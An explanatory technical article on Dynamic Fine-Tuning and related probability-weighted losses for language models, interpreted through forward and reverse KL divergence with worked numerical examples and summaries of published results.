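# Probability-weighted fine-tuning of language models, read through forward and reverse KL divergence

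## What do forward and reverse KL divergence ask of a language model?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses worth imitating, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) in those responses. SFT is simple and takes little compute, but it often generalises less well than reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers. Since 2025 researchers have proposed variants of SFT whose only change is to multiply the loss on each token by a weight that grows with the token's probability under a model. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best known variant, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), in which the weight is the probability that the model being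 trained currently gives the token.

Discussions of these methods often borrow a contrast from statistics between forward and reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. SFT minimises the forward KL, which is said to make a model cover everything in the data. Reducing the weight of unlikely tokens in the loss looks like a step towards minimising the reverse KL, which is said to make a model concentrate on a few likely options and drop the rest. Both descriptions are partly true, but they depend on a condition about what the model can represent, which people often leave out.

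### Logits, probabilities and the loss

A language model writes one token at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a real number for every token v in its vocabulary, the token's logit z(v), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum over all tokens u.

An exponential is always positive, so no token has zero probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. The entropy of the distribution at one position, H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v), measures how spread out the distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens share it equally.

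At each position, the training text contains one token, called the demonstrated token. The SFT loss is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for that token, summed over the response. With natural logarithms, a demonstrated token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61.

Now let q be the distribution from which the demonstrations came: for each stretch of text, the probabilities of the next token in whatever source produced the data. (Authors disagree about the letters, and many write P for the data and Q for the model.) The average loss over tokens drawn from q is

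−Σ q log p = −Σ q log q + Σ q log(q/p)
= H(q) + KL(q‖p).

The first term is the entropy of the data. It does not depend on the model's parameters, so minimising the average log loss is the same as minimising KL(q‖p), the forward KL. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (Jha, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proves the identity for whole responses too. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the token losses add up to the loss on the sequence.

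In practice, the training data are only samples from q. A fine-tuning set often has one response per prompt, so the loss at each position uses a one-hot target, with probability 1 for the observed token and 0 for all others. The equivalence with forward KL holds on average over many samples.

### The two directions

The two divergences are

forward: KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p), an average over tokens drawn from the data;
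reverse: KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), an average over tokens drawn from the model.

Each divergence is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Suppose the source continues the text "Twelve divided by four" with "is" or "equals" equally often, and almost never with "weighs". The table shows how two models score against that source. One spreads its probability too widely, and the other gives "equals" almost no probability.

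| | "is" | "equals" | "weighs" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, q | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | | |
| Spread-out model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Concentrated model | 0.989 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

The spread-out model has the lower forward KL, but the concentrated model has the lower reverse KL. To see why, suppose the concentrated model's probability for "equals" falls from 0.01 to one in a million. The forward KL rises from 1.61 to 6.21, and it can grow without limit because the term q log(q/p) goes to infinity as p goes to zero. The reverse KL rises only from 0.64 to 0.69, because its term for "equals" is multiplied by p, which is close to zero. Ignoring half of the data therefore raises the reverse KL to about log 2 at most.

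The other fault, putting probability on nonsense, has the opposite effect. Suppose the spread-out model keeps 20% of its probability on "weighs" while the frequency of "weighs" in the source drops from one in a thousand to one in a million. The reverse KL rises from 0.88 to 2.26, and it would be infinite if the word never occurred. The forward KL stays at 0.22 because the nonsense affects it only by taking probability away from the two good words. Taking away a fifth adds log(1/0.8) = 0.22.

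Textbooks call these properties zero-avoiding (forward) and zero-forcing (reverse). Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MixCE*, blame the zero-avoiding property for a familiar weakness of models trained by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the log loss. If the training data contain noise, the model has to cover it too, and so gives substantial probability to text that no human would write. The zero-avoiding property also applies to groups of responses, not just single tokens. Jha and colleagues show that if a set of responses has share a of the data and share b of the model's output, the forward KL is at least a log(a/b) + (1−a) log((1−a)/(1−b)), which grows without limit as b approaches zero. Forward KL therefore penalises a model for dropping any mode, meaning a group of similar responses with a large share of the probability.

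### What holds the reverse KL open

The reverse KL splits into two parts that pull against each other:

KL(p‖q) = −Σ p log q − H(p).

The first part, the reverse cross-entropy, is low when the model's samples are likely under the data distribution. Minimizing it alone would make the model always produce the single most likely continuation. The second part subtracts the model's entropy, so minimizing it spreads probability across more continuations.

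In this example, the entropy term accounts for the whole gap of 0.64 in reverse KL between the concentrated model and a model that matches the data perfectly. Both have a reverse cross-entropy of 0.70, because "is" and "equals" are equally likely in the data and this term therefore doesn't depend on how a model divides its probability between them. Their entropies are 0.06 and 0.70 respectively. Without the entropy term, nothing in the objective would keep a model from dropping "equals". If "is" were even slightly more likely in the data, the reverse cross-entropy alone would be lowest for a model that never writes "equals". An objective that keeps only the cross-entropy therefore narrows a model's output much more than reverse KL does, though the two objectives are easy to confuse.

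Reverse KL is also difficult to compute in practice because it requires log q for whatever the model produces, which a finite set of demonstrations doesn't provide. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, made this point about generative models in general, noting that reverse KL against a finite sample is undefined for a model that gives everything some probability. Most of the evidence on the two directions in language models comes instead from distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model whose probabilities are all available.

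### One bell curve, two peaks

The usual illustration fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Minimizing forward KL spreads the curve over both peaks and puts much of its mass in the valley between them, so forward KL is called "mode-covering". Reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" because minimizing it places the curve on one peak and ignores the other.

This picture depends on the model having only one peak. Huszár notes that the two directions differ most when the model cannot represent the data, and that both reach their minimum at p = q when it can. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives an exact result for data made of several non-overlapping components and a model that can hold only one of them. The reverse KL for choosing a component is then minus the log of its weight, so it is lowest for the heaviest component, and the formula contains no term for the components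 left out. The log 2 in the earlier example is an instance of this formula. Outside such clean cases, reverse KL settles on a single peak less reliably. In *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a bell curve fitted by reverse KL to a mixture of two covered both of them, because the entropy term favors some width.

A softmax over tokens is nothing like a bell curve. At a single position it can match any distribution that has no exact zeros, with as many peaks as needed. On this ground Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, argued that neither mode-seeking nor its counterpart occurs in language-model distillation. They trained toy softmax models towards targets of several shapes, and after 200 epochs both directions had reached the target. The gradients with respect to the logits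 explain why:

forward: p(v) − q(v);
reverse: p(v) · [log(p(v)/q(v)) − KL(p‖q)].

The forward gradient is zero for all tokens only when p = q. The reverse gradient is zero for all tokens only when the ratio p/q is the same for every token. Since both distributions sum to one, that ratio must be 1, so again p = q.

Forward and reverse KL have the same minimum, at p = q, but training on them may not give the same result. The reverse gradient is multiplied by p(v), so it can be very small for a token the model considers unlikely. In the earlier example, where the model gives "equals" one chance in a million, the forward gradient on that logit is about 0.5 in size and the reverse gradient about 0.000014, some 36,000 times smaller. A model that starts far from q may therefore not reach the minimum of the reverse KL in any affordable training run. Wu, Tao and colleagues acknowledge that language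 models seldom train for long enough to converge. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) goes further, arguing that the assumptions of sufficient capacity and exact optimisation rarely hold when the vocabulary is large and the student is much smaller than its teacher.

Capacity also limits a whole model differently than it limits a single position, because the same weights have to serve every context. In *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) isolate this effect with a toy model, a single softmax layer that must predict the next token in many contexts at once. With few contexts, the student matches its teacher closely and the direction of the KL hardly matters. With more contexts than the weights can fit, forward KL leaves the student with higher entropy than the teacher, and reverse KL leaves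 it with lower entropy. The exception is when the task is so hard, or the teacher so diffuse, that the entropy term dominates and reverse KL inflates the student's entropy too.

For the forward direction, they show that once training has converged, the model's average entropy exactly equals the training loss, which is the data's entropy plus the remaining forward KL. They checked this on OLMo 2, a family of open models with public training data, and it held closely after pretraining and again after SFT, each time on the data the model had last seen. So SFT does leave a model of limited capacity more spread out than its fine-tuning data. But those data usually have low entropy, and the OLMo models had less entropy after SFT than before it.

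This seems to me the right weight to put on the textbook picture

: a real tendency of models that fall short of their data, and no law about the divergences themselves.

### Reward and the reverse direction

In reinforcement learning the model writes a response y, something scores it with a reward R(y), and training maximises the expected reward, Σ p(y) R(y). Since the gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, the gradient of this sum is

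E[R(y) ∇ log p(y)], with y drawn from the model.

This is the policy gradient. SFT also follows the average of ∇ log p(y), but over responses from the demonstrations and without multiplying by a reward. The argument for DFT starts from the similarity between these two formulas.

Expected reward has no entropy term, and its maximum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and note that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. The common remedy is to subtract a penalty, β KL(p‖p₀), for moving away from the starting model p₀. Define a target t that tilts the starting model towards high reward:

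t(y) = p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting log t = log p₀ + R/β − log Z into the reverse KL gives

KL(p‖t) = KL(p‖p₀) − E[R]/β + log Z.

Multiplying the right-hand side by −β gives the penalised reward minus the constant β log Z. Maximising reward with a KL penalty is therefore equivalent to minimising a reverse KL with the tilted model t as the target, and this objective does not include q, the distribution of the demonstrations.

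The choice of target distribution can matter more than the direction of the KL divergence. With β = 0.1, the target multiplies the starting model's ratio between the probability of a response with reward 1 and that of a response with reward 0 by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. But two correct responses with equal reward keep the ratio they had in the starting model, however small β is. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that the objective often specifies a narrow target, so even a model that matched it perfectly would give narrow output. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowness to limited capacity. A model can easily learn one correct answer token by token, but spreading probability over all correct answers in the right proportions requires coordination at every branching point,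 so training with a weak penalty drifts towards the easier solution. The two accounts are compatible, but only the second depends on the bell-curve explanation.

SFT takes its average over the data, where the penalty for missing a mode is unbounded, so people call it mode-covering. Reinforcement learning takes its average over the model's own responses, where there is no direct penalty for a mode the model never produces, so people call it mode-seeking. Jha and colleagues use both labels this way. But SFT and reinforcement learning also differ in where the training text comes from, and Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, point out that this choice is separate from the direction of the KL. Zucchet and Linderman varied the two independently while distilling larger Qwen3 models into one of 0.6 billion parameters. Forward KL raised the student's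 entropy and reverse KL lowered it regardless of the text's source, and the direction had two to three times the effect of the source. DFT trains on fixed demonstrations, as SFT does, and changes only the weights on their tokens, so neither label automatically applies to it.

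## What does weighting the loss by the model's own probability change?

DFT multiplies the log loss on each demonstrated token by the model's own probability for that token. A token with probability 0.9 keeps nine tenths of its loss, and a token with probability 0.01 keeps a hundredth. Wu and colleagues derived this factor by rewriting SFT as a form of reinforcement learning. The rewriting is exact for whole responses, but the method they tested needs a further step that their argument does not include.

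### The factor 1/p

Let y* be the demonstrated response to a prompt. To compare SFT with the policy gradient, Wu and colleagues turn the SFT gradient, ∇ log p(y*), into an average over the model's own responses. They use importance sampling, which computes an average under one distribution from samples of another by weighting each sample with the ratio of its two probabilities. The demonstration has probability 1 on y* and the model has probability p(y) on each response y, so

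∇ log p(y*) = E[ (1[y = y*] / p(y)) ∇ log p(y) ], with y drawn from the model.

The symbol 1[y = y*] equals 1 if the model happens to write exactly the demonstrated response and 0 otherwise.

The right-hand side is a policy gradient with the reward 1[y = y*] / p(y). The reward is zero unless the response matches the demonstration word for word, and a match gets a larger reward the less likely it was. A match with probability one half gets a reward of 2, and one with probability one in a million gets a million. Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's weak generalisation to the factor 1/p. They argue that it makes the gradient excessively large when the model gives the demonstration a low probability, and that training then overfits rare exact matches.

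I think this diagnosis overstates the problem. A response with probability one in a million gets a reward of a million, but the model writes it only once in a million samples, so the two cancel in the average. SFT never draws those samples anyway, because it computes the gradient directly from the demonstration. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the gradient on the demonstrated token's logit as a "gate" times the prediction error 1 − p. For SFT the gate is always 1, so the gradient on that logit is largest for unlikely tokens but never exceeds 1 in size.

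The remedy is to multiply by p(y*), which cancels 1/p and leaves a reward of 1 for the demonstration and 0 for everything else. The loss becomes

−sg[p(y*)] log p(y*),

where sg is the stop-gradient, an instruction to treat the bracketed quantity as a constant when computing the gradient. It matters a good deal here. The full derivative of −p log p with respect to p is −(1 + log p), which is positive whenever p is below 1/e, or about 0.37. Without the stop-gradient, training would therefore push down every demonstration that the model considers less likely than that.

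Wu and colleagues compare DFT's constant reward of 1 to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and gives every correct one the same reward. The comparison holds only partly, because a checker also rewards correct solutions that differ from the demonstration, and DFT does not. *InfoSFT* (2026) generalizes the reward from 1 to any function Ω of the demonstration's probability p, which gives the demonstration's gradient a weight of p Ω(p). SFT is the case Ω = 1/p, and DFT is the case Ω = 1.

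### From whole responses to single tokens

The probability of a whole response is a product over its tokens, and it shrinks very quickly. If every token has probability 0.8, a response of 300 tokens has probability of about 10⁻²⁹. A response of 200 such tokens would get about five billion times as much weight, simply for being shorter. To avoid this numerical trouble, Wu and colleagues weight each token's loss by that token's own probability:

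DFT loss = −Σ sg[p_t] log p_t, with the sum over positions t,

where p_t is the model's probability for the demonstrated token at position t, given the demonstrated text before it. They present this as a practical choice and cite a precedent in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that also applies importance weights token by token.

Using token weights instead of a whole-response weight also changes what training maximises. Under the whole-response weight, all tokens in a response share one factor, and training maximises the chance that the model reproduces the entire response. Under token weights, each position is a separate one-step problem. *Selective Off-Policy Reference Tuning with Plan Guidance* (2026) writes the DFT gradient this way, with the model drawing one next token after the demonstrated text and receiving a reward of 1 if it matches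 the demonstration. The text before each token still comes from the demonstration, so Li, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that averaging over the model's own next tokens is not the same as training on its own responses. As with SFT, the model is not trained to continue from its own mistakes.

Wu and colleagues compared three levels of weighting by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model already specialised in mathematics, on worked solutions. The scores are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per problem.

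| Training | Weight on each token's loss | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 15.92 |
| Sentence-level weighting | probability of the whole response | 15.75 |
| Geometric-mean weighting | geometric mean of the response's token probabilities | 17.21 |
| SFT | 1 | 18.01 |
| Token-level weighting (DFT) | the token's own probability | 31.58 |

Sentence-level weighting barely changed the model, as one would expect with weights so close to zero. The geometric mean removes the dependence on length and brings the weights back to an ordinary size, but it performed slightly worse than plain SFT. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a weak training signal.

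I think this result is more informative as a sign that DFT gains its advantage by weighting tokens *within* a response differently, which the reinforcement learning argument doesn't justify. The geometric mean gives every token in a response the same weight, so it can only favour some responses over others, and its results are close to SFT's. If this reading is right, the step taken for numerical convenience accounts for most of the effect. The evidence is a single comparison on one model, so it supports this reading but doesn't settle it.

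The poor score of the raw sequence probability does not rule out every weight that depends on more than one token. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its weights on the ratio of the model's probability to the probability under the source that generated the data. This ratio need not shrink toward zero as the text gets longer, because both probabilities shrink together. One version computes the ratio over the text that follows a token, which lowers the weight of tokens that lead into continuations the model would be unlikely to write.

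### The same gradient as 1 − p

At the level of tokens the method has a much simpler description. Write p for the probability of the demonstrated token. Since ∇ log p = ∇p / p, the weight cancels the denominator:

−sg[p] ∇ log p = −∇p = ∇(1 − p).

DFT therefore has exactly the same gradient as the loss 1 − p, as Wu and colleagues show in an appendix. This loss needs neither importance sampling nor a stop-gradient. Its average over tokens drawn from the data is 1 − Σ q p, so minimising it maximises Σ q p. This sum is the expected accuracy, the probability that a token drawn from the model matches one drawn from the data.

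The DFT loss and 1 − p have the same gradient but different values, which can make a DFT training curve misleading. The program computes the DFT loss as −p log p, which is 0.05 at p = 0.01, 0.37 at p = 0.37 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. As training makes a token more likely, as intended, its printed loss first rises and then falls, while 1 − p falls throughout.

### How hard each token pushes

With a one-hot target, the forward gradient p(v) − q(v) is p − 1 for the demonstrated token. A training step moves against the gradient, so SFT pushes that token's logit up with strength 1 − p. DFT multiplies the whole gradient by p, so the push becomes p(1 − p).

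| Probability of the demonstrated token | Push under SFT, 1 − p | Push under DFT, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

The two methods hardly differ for a token the model already expects, but for a token with probability 0.01, the push under DFT is a hundred times smaller than under SFT. That token pushes about ten times as hard as a token at 0.9 under SFT, but only about a ninth as hard under DFT. The DFT push is largest at p = 0.5 and symmetrical around it, so a token at 0.01, which the model has yet to learn, pushes no harder than one at 0.99, which it already predicts almost perfectly.

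At a single position, the weight changes only the size of the gradient. SFT and DFT both raise the demonstrated token's logit and lower the other logits in the same proportions, and Li, He and colleagues prove that no non-negative weight can reverse this direction. But all positions share the same model parameters, and each update adds up the gradients from thousands of tokens. Changing the relative sizes of these gradients changes the direction of their sum, so DFT is not equivalent to SFT with smaller steps. Wu and colleagues trained the same model with both methods at four learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.0002, and DFT performed better at every one.

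### A family of losses, and one that leans the other way

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, place SFT and DFT in a single family of losses with one parameter, α:

(1 − p^α) / α.

As α approaches 0, this becomes −log p, the SFT loss. At α = 1 it is 1 − p, and they call DFT essentially equivalent to this case. The push on the demonstrated token's logit is p^α (1 − p), which is the SFT push multiplied by p^α. It peaks at p = α/(1 + α), which is about 0.09 for α = 0.1, 0.5 for α = 1, and 0.91 for α = 10. Raising α moves the strongest push from tokens the model gives low probability to tokens it already gives high probability. At α = 10, the push is only about 0.0005 even for a token with probability 0.5. Wang and colleagues derived the same family of losses from a generalised logarithm, and note that for α between 0 and 1 it matches a loss that earlier researchers had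 studied for noisy labels.

Li and colleagues call a loss "prior-leaning" if most of its gradient weight falls on tokens of medium to high probability, and "prior-averse" if most of it falls on tokens of low probability. The "prior" is what the model learned in pretraining. A prior-leaning loss mainly refines predictions the model already finds plausible, while a prior-averse loss puts the most weight on tokens where the model and the demonstration disagree. They do not fix the boundary between low and medium probability, but log loss is clearly prior-averse, and they count 1 − p as prior-leaning. They also test a cruder prior-leaning loss, which keeps the log loss for tokens with probability of at least 0.2 and drops all other tokens. It did about as well as 1 − p on mathematics, so removing unlikely tokens may matter more there than the exact shape of the weight.

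Focal loss, from computer vision, has the opposite tendency. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) introduced it for locating objects in images, where the combined loss from an enormous number of easy examples overwhelms the loss from the hard ones. It multiplies the log loss by (1 − p)^γ, which is close to 1 for an example the model gets badly wrong and close to 0 for one it confidently gets right. In the original experiments, γ = 2 worked best.

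Li and colleagues work out the resulting push on the logit:

(1 − p)^γ · [(1 − p) − γ p log p].

With γ = 2 this gives 0.003 at p = 0.9, 0.30 at p = 0.5 and 1.06 at p = 0.01. The push from the unlikely token is 7% larger than under SFT, while the push from the likely token is about one thirty-fifth as large. Focal loss is thus more prior-averse than log loss, mostly because it shrinks the push from tokens the model already finds likely. Wu and colleagues present DFT as a deliberate inversion of focal loss, arguing that the main worry used to be underfitting and is now overfitting and memorisation.

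The inversion makes sense if unlikely tokens are mostly noise, but a token can also be unlikely because the model lacks a fact that the demonstration supplies, or because it favors a different wording that is just as good. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, call this ambiguity a critical limitation of weighting by probability or loss alone. The same objection applies to focal loss. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) points out that as a token's probability increases, its weight always falls under focal loss and always rises under DFT.

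The surrounding text can sometimes distinguish the two causes. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning*, examined low-probability tokens in biomedical articles and found that 12.5% of the scattered ones belonged to names of biomedical entities, compared with 60.9% of those in long runs. Their method therefore weights each token by its probability divided by the average probability in a 256-token window around it, capped at 1. A token with probability 0.10 gets a weight of 0.115 if its window averages 0.87, but 0.50 if its window averages 0.20. DFT would give it 0.10 in both cases. In a set of mathematics solutions, the contrast nearly vanished, with biomedical names accounting for 3.0% of scattered tokens and 3.2% of those in long runs. But biomedical names are a poor guide to what matters in a proof, so this result is weak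 evidence about whether context could help there too.

### What the weighted loss aims at

One can also describe a loss by the distribution it pulls the model towards. For cross-entropy with a fixed target distribution s, the gradient on each logit is p(v) − s(v). Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, run this relation backwards. Given any loss whose gradient on the logit of token v is g(v), they define its induced target as

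s(v) = p(v) − g(v).

Cross-entropy towards that target would produce the same gradient at that moment. For SFT the calculation returns the one-hot target, whatever the model currently believes. For DFT, with p again the probability of the demonstrated token, it gives

demonstrated token: p + p(1 − p) = 2p − p²;
every other token v: (1 − p) · p(v).

The target probability for the demonstrated token is 0.99 when the model assigns it 0.9, 0.75 when the model assigns it 0.5, and 0.0199 when the model assigns it 0.01. The other tokens' probabilities all shrink by the same factor, so their ranking and relative shares stay the same.

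The concentrated model from the earlier example gives "is" a probability of 0.989, "equals" 0.010 and "weighs" 0.001. If the demonstration contains "equals", the SFT target is 1 for "equals" and 0 for the other two words. The DFT target is 0.979 for "is", 0.0199 for "equals" and 0.00099 for "weighs", which is almost the distribution the model already had.

The same target can be written as a mixture of the one-hot target, with weight p, and the model's current distribution, with weight 1 − p. Any token weight w between 0 and 1 gives such a mixture, with w in place of p, and for the α family w is p^α. Xie and colleagues interpret w as the degree of trust in the demonstrated token. On this reading, DFT uses the model's own probability as the measure of trust. The model's current distribution contributes no gradient as a target, so including it in the mixture weakens the update towards the demonstrated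 token without favouring any alternative.

The induced target moves at every step because it depends on the model's current distribution. A token with probability 0.5 has a target of 0.75, but once it reaches 0.75, its target becomes 0.94. The target therefore gives the direction of the next update, not the point where training ends. When a demonstrated token has probability near zero, the target is nearly identical to the current model, so that position contributes almost nothing to the update and the token's probability can rise only slowly. Xie and colleagues consider this a defect when the low probability reflects missing knowledge, since SFT is meant to supply that knowledge.

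## Is the weighted loss a reverse KL divergence?

Three groups derived DFT's gradient, or something very close to it, between 2020 and 2023, before DFT appeared in 2025. One of them started from reverse KL, and its derivation is the best argument that DFT minimises a kind of reverse KL. The derivation takes only a few lines, but it drops or replaces most of what distinguishes reverse KL from other objectives.

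### From reverse cross-entropy to DFT's gradient

Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop language models from giving probability to text that no human would write. They proposed training on a mixture of the ordinary log loss and the reverse cross-entropy, −Σ p log q, which is reverse KL without its entropy term. They dropped the entropy term before deriving anything, arguing that the log loss in the mixture already keeps the model's distribution wide. That argument is fair for a mixture, but it doesn't apply to DFT, which also omits the entropy term but has no log loss mixed in. When the same researchers trained GPT-2 models without the log loss, the models' text degenerated.

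The derivation works with whole responses y. It flips the sign, so the aim is to maximise.

| Expression | How it follows from the line above |
|---|---|
| ∇ Σ p(y) log q(y) | starting point: reverse cross-entropy, sign flipped |
| ≈ ∇ Σ p(y) q(y) | approximation: q in place of log q |
| = Σ q(y) p(y) ∇ log p(y) | exact, since ∇p = p ∇ log p |
| = E[p(y) ∇ log p(y)], y from the data | exact: a sum weighted by q is an average over the data |
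| = E[(Π p_t) · Σ ∇ log p_t] | exact: p(y) is a product over tokens |
| ≈ E[Σ p_t ∇ log p_t] | approximation: each token's own probability in place of the product |

The last line is the direction in which DFT moves the model.

Replacing log q with q makes the method usable, because log q is not available from demonstrations for text the model writes. The sum Σ p q equals both the average of q over the model's responses and the average of p over the data's responses, and the second average requires only demonstrations and the model's own probabilities. Swapping p and q leaves the sum unchanged, so the objective has no forward or reverse direction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that after this step they are no longer optimising reverse cross-entropy. They are optimising expected accuracy, which one of them, Ozan İrsoy, had proposed in 2019 for training classifiers.

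The replacement also removes the zero-forcing property. Take the spread-out model from the earlier example, which puts 20% of its probability on "weighs", and let the frequency of "weighs" in the source fall from one in a thousand to one in a million. The reverse cross-entropy rises from 1.94 to 3.32, while the expected accuracy barely improves, from 0.3998 to 0.4000. A model that wastes a fifth of its probability loses about a fifth of its expected accuracy, whether the wasted words are rare or impossible. The same is true of forward KL. Because Σ p q is at least exp(Σ p log q), a low reverse cross-entropy guarantees a high expected accuracy. But the converse is needed here, and a high expected accuracy does not guarantee a low reverse cross-entropy.

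Zhang and colleagues replace the product of the token probabilities with each token's own probability, which they call a rough approximation. They do this for the same numerical reasons as Wu and colleagues did later. Suppose a response has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 and 0.9. The product gives all four a weight of about 0.007, so one unlikely token nearly removes the whole response from training. With token weights, the unlikely token is still nearly removed, but the other three keep a weight of 0.9.

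They also considered whether it makes sense to favour text to which a model already assigns high probability. GPT-2 large gave human text a higher average probability than text it had sampled itself, so favouring likely text should move the model towards human writing, up to a point. Text generated by always choosing the most likely next token had an even higher probability, but was repetitive. They concluded that favouring likely tokens too strongly could take the model outside the range of human text, whereas favouring likely responses too strongly would not.

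When q is available, we can measure how much of the reverse direction remains. Zhang and colleagues built an artificial source in which each word depends only on the one before it, and trained small networks on samples from it. The results below are for a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with word-pair frequencies counted from web text. The distance is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that is zero when two distributions match.

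| Training objective | Distance from the source | Average probability given to each impossible word pair |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.0810 | 0.000150 |
| Log loss mixed with exact reverse cross-entropy | 0.0744 | 0.000114 |
| Log loss mixed with the approximation | 0.0794 | 0.000142 |
| Reverse KL | 0.330 | 0.000006 |

On both measures, the approximation improved on forward KL by about a quarter as much as the exact version did. Its best mixture was 50% approximation, while the exact version needed only 1% reverse cross-entropy. These models also trained partly on log loss, so the results do not measure DFT itself, but they suggest that the derivation preserves little of the penalty on impossible text.

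### Whose text comes before the token?

There is a further substitution that the table above hides. Both KL divergences between whole responses split into sums over positions:

KL(q‖p) = Σ E[KL(q_t‖p_t)], with the preceding text drawn from the data;
KL(p‖q) = Σ E[KL(p_t‖q_t)], with the preceding text drawn from the model.

Here q_t and p_t are the two next-token distributions at position t. Piskorz and colleagues point out that these are the only exact pairings. DFT conditions on the demonstrated text, as forward KL does.

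Zhang and colleagues added a second derivation after the conference version of their paper, and it makes the substitution explicit. It treats each position separately from the start, replaces log q with q for the next token, and then replaces the model's preceding text with the data's. No product of probabilities appears, so the weights need no approximation. Because this derivation approximates the loss instead of the gradient, it also makes clear that training maximises the expected accuracy of the next token, averaged over the beginnings of demonstrations.

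Taking the preceding text from the demonstrations instead of from the model changes which predictions get trained. The concentrated model produces "equals" once in a hundred times, so under reverse KL, whatever follows "Twelve divided by four equals" would count for about a hundredth of the total. Under DFT it counts for half, because half of the demonstrations contain that wording. DFT therefore keeps training predictions that follow a word the model now rarely produces. It also gives less weight to what follows a mistake. The spread-out model produces the mistaken word "weighs" a fifth of the time, and reverse KL would evaluate what comes next just as often, while DFT would do so in only one of every thousand demonstrations.

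Piskorz and colleagues measured how much the preceding text matters for each direction of the KL. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter models on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. With forward KL, average accuracy was 71–73% for both sources of text and both learning rates. With reverse KL, it ranged from 35% to 72%. On the arithmetic task, at the lower learning rate, reverse KL did well on text that the student favoured and badly on text that the teacher favoured. They attribute this difference to the term log(p/q), which can become arbitrarily large where student and teacher disagree, so a small change in the preceding text can change the gradient enormously. With forward KL, the gradient on any logit stays between −1 and 1.

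Expected accuracy has no such logarithm, and its gradient on a logit never exceeds 1/4 in size. By the same reasoning, it should handle demonstrated text about as well as forward KL does. The experiments covered only the two KL directions, so this prediction is untested. If it is right, the lack of a logarithm partly explains why DFT can train on fixed demonstrations at all.

### Nearly the same weights from reinforcement learning

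Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, had derived almost the same method in a different way. They argued that log loss encourages recall, because the model must give probability to everything that humans write. But people who judge a model's output care about precision, which means that whatever the model writes should be something a human might have written. Pang and He measure precision as the average of log q over the model's own text. This is the reverse cross-entropy with its sign flipped, so they had the same target as the 2023 derivation.

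They treated the problem as reinforcement learning from a fixed set of demonstrations. The policy gradient is an average over the model's responses, and importance sampling turns it into an average over demonstrations. The exact weight at each position is a product of ratios, one for every token so far, between the token's probability under the model and its probability under the source. Their algorithm, GOLD, keeps only the current token's ratio. It then assumes that all N demonstrations were equally likely, which makes the denominator a constant that one can ignore. With the simplest of their three rewards, 1 for every demonstration and 0 for anything else, the result is

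Σ p_t ∇ log p_t,

the same expression as before.

The result depends on treating the denominator q as a constant. If the true q had stayed in the ratio, averaging (p/q) ∇ log p over tokens from the data would cancel it and leave the gradient of the total probability that the model gives to tokens the source ever produces. Moving probability between "is", "equals" and even "weighs" would not change that objective, since all three occur. With a constant denominator, the factor q remains, so each token counts in proportion to its frequency and the objective becomes Σ q p. The derivation from reverse cross-entropy reaches the same objective more explicitly, by making q the reward.

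Unlike DFT, GOLD starts from a model already trained on the same data with log loss. It takes its weights from a periodically updated copy of the model and can set a floor on them. Pang and He tried floors up to 0.2. With a floor of 0.1, a token with probability 0.01 gets ten times the weight that DFT would give it. Their other two rewards use a model trained with log loss to estimate q, which restores some of the information that the constant reward discards. In writing questions about a passage, log loss scored 14.23 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human reference. The constant reward scored 14.96, and the two estimated rewards scored 15.93 and 16.10.

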